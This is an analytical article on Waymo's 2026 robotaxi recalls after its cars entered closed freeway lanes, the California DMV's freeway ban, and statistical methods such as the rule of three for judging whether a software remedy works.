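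Waymo only outlined its remedy in the version of the notice that NHTSA received on 17 June. According to the July version, the new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight relative to other hazards, and slows the car when it detects that the car may be in one. Slowing from 65 mph (105 km/h) to 35 mph (56 km/h) would cut the stopping distance from 75 metres to 25 metres for a car that takes half a second to respond and brakes at 7 m/s².

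Waymo also does more now to identify planned construction zones and keep cars away from them, and its remote assistants can do more to help a car that has entered one. Better information about planned works might have prevented all six entries in Phoenix, where crews had scheduled the closures, but it would not help when a crew closes a lane at short notice after a crash.

Sources differ by about a month on when Waymo returned to freeways. According to Waymo's notice, the company began updating its cars on 16 June, began to resume freeway operations on 25 June, and had updated every driverless car by 29 June. But *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Waymo brought freeway rides back gradually from late July. Both dates could be right if the first trips carried no public passengers.

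### Eleven more in the autumn

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo car tried to get past a traffic break on Interstate 280, in which Highway Patrol vehicles hold back all the traffic behind them. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) gives both dates, citing the California DMV. The car on Interstate 280 drove briefly onto the shoulder, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes a widely shared video in which an officer swerves in front of the car to make it slow down.

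The summer update had included a better response to emergency vehicles, but only when a car detects that it may be in a construction zone. The traffic break on Interstate 280 was on an open freeway, so the update may not have applied there.

Waymo filed a second freeway recall on 19 November. Rivers reports from the documents that there were eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, presumably including those near Burlingame. On 6 November, Waymo made a change to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. Wilkins calls this a software update, although the stated purpose sounds more like a limit on trips. Rivers reports three more incidents on 9 November, in which three cars drove into lanes that crews had marked off with cones.

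| Date in 2026 | Event | Driverless freeway service |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six entries in Phoenix | Restricted, then eased |
| 18 May | Seven entries in the Bay Area | Stopped on 19 May |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updates its cars | Return begins on 25 June or in late July |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight closed-lane incidents | Continues, with a change on 6 November |
| 9 November | Three more entries | Continues |
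| 11 November | DMV order | Barred in California, paused elsewhere |
| 19 November | Waymo files the second freeway recall | Still stopped |

Waymo should have stopped its freeway service by 6 November at the latest. It had already recalled its cars for this defect and told NHTSA the remedy was in place, but three cars had just entered a work zone. Instead it tried and failed to reduce the number of closures its cars would meet.

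The DMV's order of 11 November bars driverless Waymo cars from every freeway in California. It applies to the permits for both public service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). Waymo paused freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin the same day, though the public learned of the order and the pause only on 17 November. The company still tests on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

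The second recall covers 4,488 fifth- and sixth-generation vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. At the end of November Waymo was still working on a remedy and was keeping the cars off freeways in the meantime. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes another recall, filed on the same day as the second, about cars at junctions where an officer directs traffic. Waymo had finished the update for that problem on 6 November, before filing the recall.

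### What the DMV can restrict

Until April 2026, the California DMV could only suspend or revoke a company's permit, which is why it had to ask Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily in 2023. The DMV announced that the new regulations let it restrict the size of a fleet and where, how fast and in what weather the cars may drive. The California State Assembly adds the options of reducing the hours of operation and requiring a test driver or support staff in the car under certain conditions.

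These powers let the DMV limit its order to freeways, so Waymo kept its service on ordinary streets. The full suspension of Cruise in 2023, by contrast, ended that company's driverless service in California. A regulator that can only shut down a whole service may wait too long because the penalty seems out of proportion to the fault. Because the DMV had a narrower measure, it could act six days after the entries near Burlingame, although nobody had been hurt.

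The department justified the order by calling Waymo's driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety". The law firm Covington lists an imminent hazard among the findings that allow the DMV to revoke a permit. An unreasonable risk of accident or injury is another, but the regulations do not define what makes a risk unreasonable.

The DMV had good reason to bar the cars from all freeways, though it could have issued a still narrower order that applied only after dark, when road crews do much of their work, or only near planned works. The traffic break on Interstate 280 was not a construction closure, and a list of planned works does not include emergency ones. Waymo had also tried to keep its cars away from closed lanes on 6 November, but three of them entered such lanes on the 9th.

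To have a restriction lifted, a company submits data on how it has corrected the deficiencies. The DMV wants evidence that Waymo's cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations, but the published conditions do not specify how much evidence would be enough. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the department also noted that the November incidents followed "prior restrictions and corrective actions" after the incidents of 18 May. The department will therefore presumably want more than an announcement that Waymo has updated the software.

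### The case for keeping the cars on the freeway

Waymo points out that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit in the closed-lane incidents that led to the new recall, and calls them "largely isolated incidents". It also claims that over more than 270 million driverless miles to the end of June 2026, its vehicles had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse.

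If those figures hold on freeways, the ban could cause some injuries. People who cannot get a driverless ride on the freeway may drive themselves or take a taxi with a human driver. Others will take Waymo on city streets, where the trip is longer and passes more junctions and pedestrians. The ban will affect airport trips most. Philip Koopman told The New York Times that airports are a large part of the value Waymo could gain and that reaching San Francisco's airport by surface streets is "not a lot of fun" (WFTV, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways*, 2026).

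Koopman nevertheless supports the ban, which he says is firmer than regulators' past actions. William Riggs, who defended Waymo after the San Francisco blackout, still considers automated vehicles safer than human drivers. But he told the television station KGO that they often cannot understand context even when they can identify everything on the road, which fits the case of a car passing between two cones.

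A robotaxi company barred from freeways can still carry passengers on other roads, but a long-distance lorry would lose most of its use. Aurora, which develops driverless lorries, plans to add 200 of them by the end of 2026, according to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026). A similar order would harm its business far more than it harms Waymo's.

### The case for stopping

The lack of injuries in the 11 autumn incidents is weak evidence that the risk was low. If each entry had a 24% chance of injuring someone, there would still be a 5% chance that all 11 would end without an injury, so the record does not rule out a risk that high. The true risk is probably much lower, because many closed lanes are empty for most of their length, but 11 incidents without an injury are too few to establish that.

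The repetition matters more because it casts doubt on Waymo's tests as well as its cars. After the April entries Waymo changed its procedures, but seven cars went into closed lanes in May. It then changed the software as well, and its tests led it to believe that the defect was gone, but cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into a similar pattern with school buses. Waymo had updated its software late in 2025 to stop its cars from passing buses with flashing red lights, and the agency is examining whether the update worked. Most of the violations under review happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update, according to The Straits Times.

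The people at risk are also unusually exposed. Someone resurfacing a lane at night, unlike a passenger, has not chosen to take the risk of a driverless car. They depend on drivers to stay on the other side of the cones, and may have their back to traffic that, at 65 mph, covers 30 metres in about a second.

On balance, the case for stopping is stronger because Waymo can offer most of its trips without freeways, a single bad entry could kill several people, and the company did not know why its first remedy had failed. The case would be weaker if the defect had appeared only once and Waymo had already shown by tests that its remedy worked.

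### What a crash rate averages out

Even if every figure in Waymo's crash record is correct, the DMV's concern remains. Freeway construction zones make up a tiny part of the driving it covers, so the record, like Tesla's average over all weather, can look good despite poor performance in rare conditions.

Suppose that 5% of the 270 million miles were on freeways and that 0.1% of those freeway miles were alongside or inside active works. That comes to 13,500 miles. Suppose also that the cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers everywhere else, but are twenty times as dangerous as human drivers near the works. With h as the human crash rate, the average for the whole fleet is

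0.99995 × 0.18h + 0.00005 × 20h ≈ 0.181h.

Waymo would then have 81.9% fewer injury crashes overall, which rounds to 82%. The danger near the works would disappear in the rounding.

A separate count of injury crashes in construction zones would help only after a long time. If human drivers have one injury crash every 300,000 miles, a car that is twenty times as dangerous has one every 15,000. That car would still have a 41% chance of driving 13,500 miles without an injury crash. It therefore makes more sense to count entries into closed lanes, which are far more common than injuries and usually come before them.

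The record also covers older software. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Fortune that Waymo's cars and software change constantly, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from past miles. The figures end in June, just as the freeway remedy reached the cars, so they provide almost no evidence of how well it works.

Raw crash counts are also weak evidence against Waymo. Land Line reports that Waymo was involved in 536 of the 572 automated-vehicle crashes recorded in California by 19 November 2026, or 94%. That share mostly reflects whose cars are on the road, since the State Assembly's paper describes Waymo as the only company with a permit for driverless public service. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled last year as the fleet grew, while the newspaper's analysis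 of federal data found a falling crash rate per million miles. Both trends can be true, but neither measures how the cars handle closed lanes.

### The rule of three

What the DMV needs to know is how often a car that meets a closed lane drives into it. Call that probability p. If a car meets n closures, each an independent test, and stays out of all of them, the probability of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually take as the upper bound the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

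(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three, which gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate when no failures have occurred. The last column of the table assumes that the fleet encounters 100 closures a night.

| Closures met without an entry | 95% upper bound on p | Entries that the bound still allows |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | 10 a night |
| 300 | About 1% | 1 a night |
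| 3,000 | About 0.1% | 1 every 10 nights |
| 30,000 | About 0.01% | 1 every 100 nights |

Three hundred clean encounters in a row would not show that a remedy had any effect. Suppose that before the update the cars entered 1 in every 500 closed lanes they encountered. If the update changed nothing, there would still be a 55% chance of 300 clean encounters in a row. It would take about 1,500 to bring that chance down to 5%, and about 15,000 to show that the rate had fallen to a tenth of what it was.

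Test mileage is a poor measure of how often a car has met a specific situation, such as a road closure. California requires a company to test a car for 50,000 miles at each stage before driverless public service. If a car meets one closure every 500 miles, it will meet only 100 over that distance. Even if it handles all of them correctly, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate at closures is about 3%.

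The rule also requires the encounters to be independent, but Waymo's failures have been clustered, with the 13 spring entries happening on just three dates. If ten cars pass the same cones on the same night with the same software, they will probably all do the same thing. In that case, 300 encounters at 30 closures amount to about 30 tests, and the upper bound is about 10% instead of 1%. If a region has 30 separate closures a night, collecting 3,000 takes 100 nights, however many cars take part. Waymo says its first freeway pause lasted 37 days, long enough to collect about 1,100 at that rate.

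Closures also vary in type. If 290 of the 300 encounters are ordinary lane closures and ten are police traffic breaks, the upper bound for traffic breaks alone is 26%. The DMV should therefore ask for separate results for closed ramps, coned lanes, traffic breaks and emergency works, by day and by night. A clean record also applies only to the software version that produced it, so the count should strictly restart at zero if an update changes how the car recognises cones or weighs hazards.

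Waymo's tests with specialists at the wheel can supply much of this evidence without endangering road crews, provided that the company counts failures honestly. A specialist who sees a car heading for the cones will take over before it enters the coned-off area. Waymo has to count that takeover as a failure unless it can show that the car would have stayed out on its own.

### Why simulated encounters count for less

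Waymo could run a million closures on its computers in the time it takes to meet a few hundred on the road. But the upper bound from a simulation applies only to the situations that the simulation reproduces. Let f be the share of real closures with some feature that it leaves out, such as cones that a lorry has knocked over or a sign half hidden by dust. In the worst case the car fails in all of them, so

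p ≤ p_sim + f,

where p_sim is the upper bound from the simulation. If f is 2%, a million perfect runs still leave an upper bound of about 2%. More runs lower p_sim but do not change f, and only experience on real roads can show how large f is.

Simulated encounters are rarely independent either. Engineers often create thousands of them by varying the speed, lighting and traffic in a few recorded scenes. The variations may miss a weakness in the software that none of the original scenes exposes. Developers also use the same scenes to improve the software, so a good score partly shows that it has learned them.

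Simulation is still the right place to begin. If the new software enters a closed lane in a replay of 18 May or 5 November, Waymo learns that the software is not ready without putting anyone at risk. Engineers can also add a worker who steps out from behind a lorry, a test that would be too dangerous on a real freeway. A failure in simulation is good evidence against returning to service, but a success only justifies moving on to the next test.

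### Ending the withdrawal in stages

The DMV could use its new powers to let Waymo return to freeways in stages. It could first require a specialist in every car, then allow driverless trips by day on stretches without planned works, and later allow them at night. Before each stage, Waymo and the department should agree on how many encounters the stage needs and how many entries would end it.

Ending a stage at the first entry into a closed lane would often stop good software. Suppose the target is one entry in 5,000 closures and a stage covers 3,000 independent ones. Software that exactly meets the target has a 45% chance of at least one entry. If the stage ends at the second entry instead, the chance of stopping such software falls to 12%, while software that enters 1 in 500 closed lanes has a 98% chance of being stopped. This looser limit should apply in the stage that has a specialist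 at the wheel, because the specialist can brake before the car reaches the crew.
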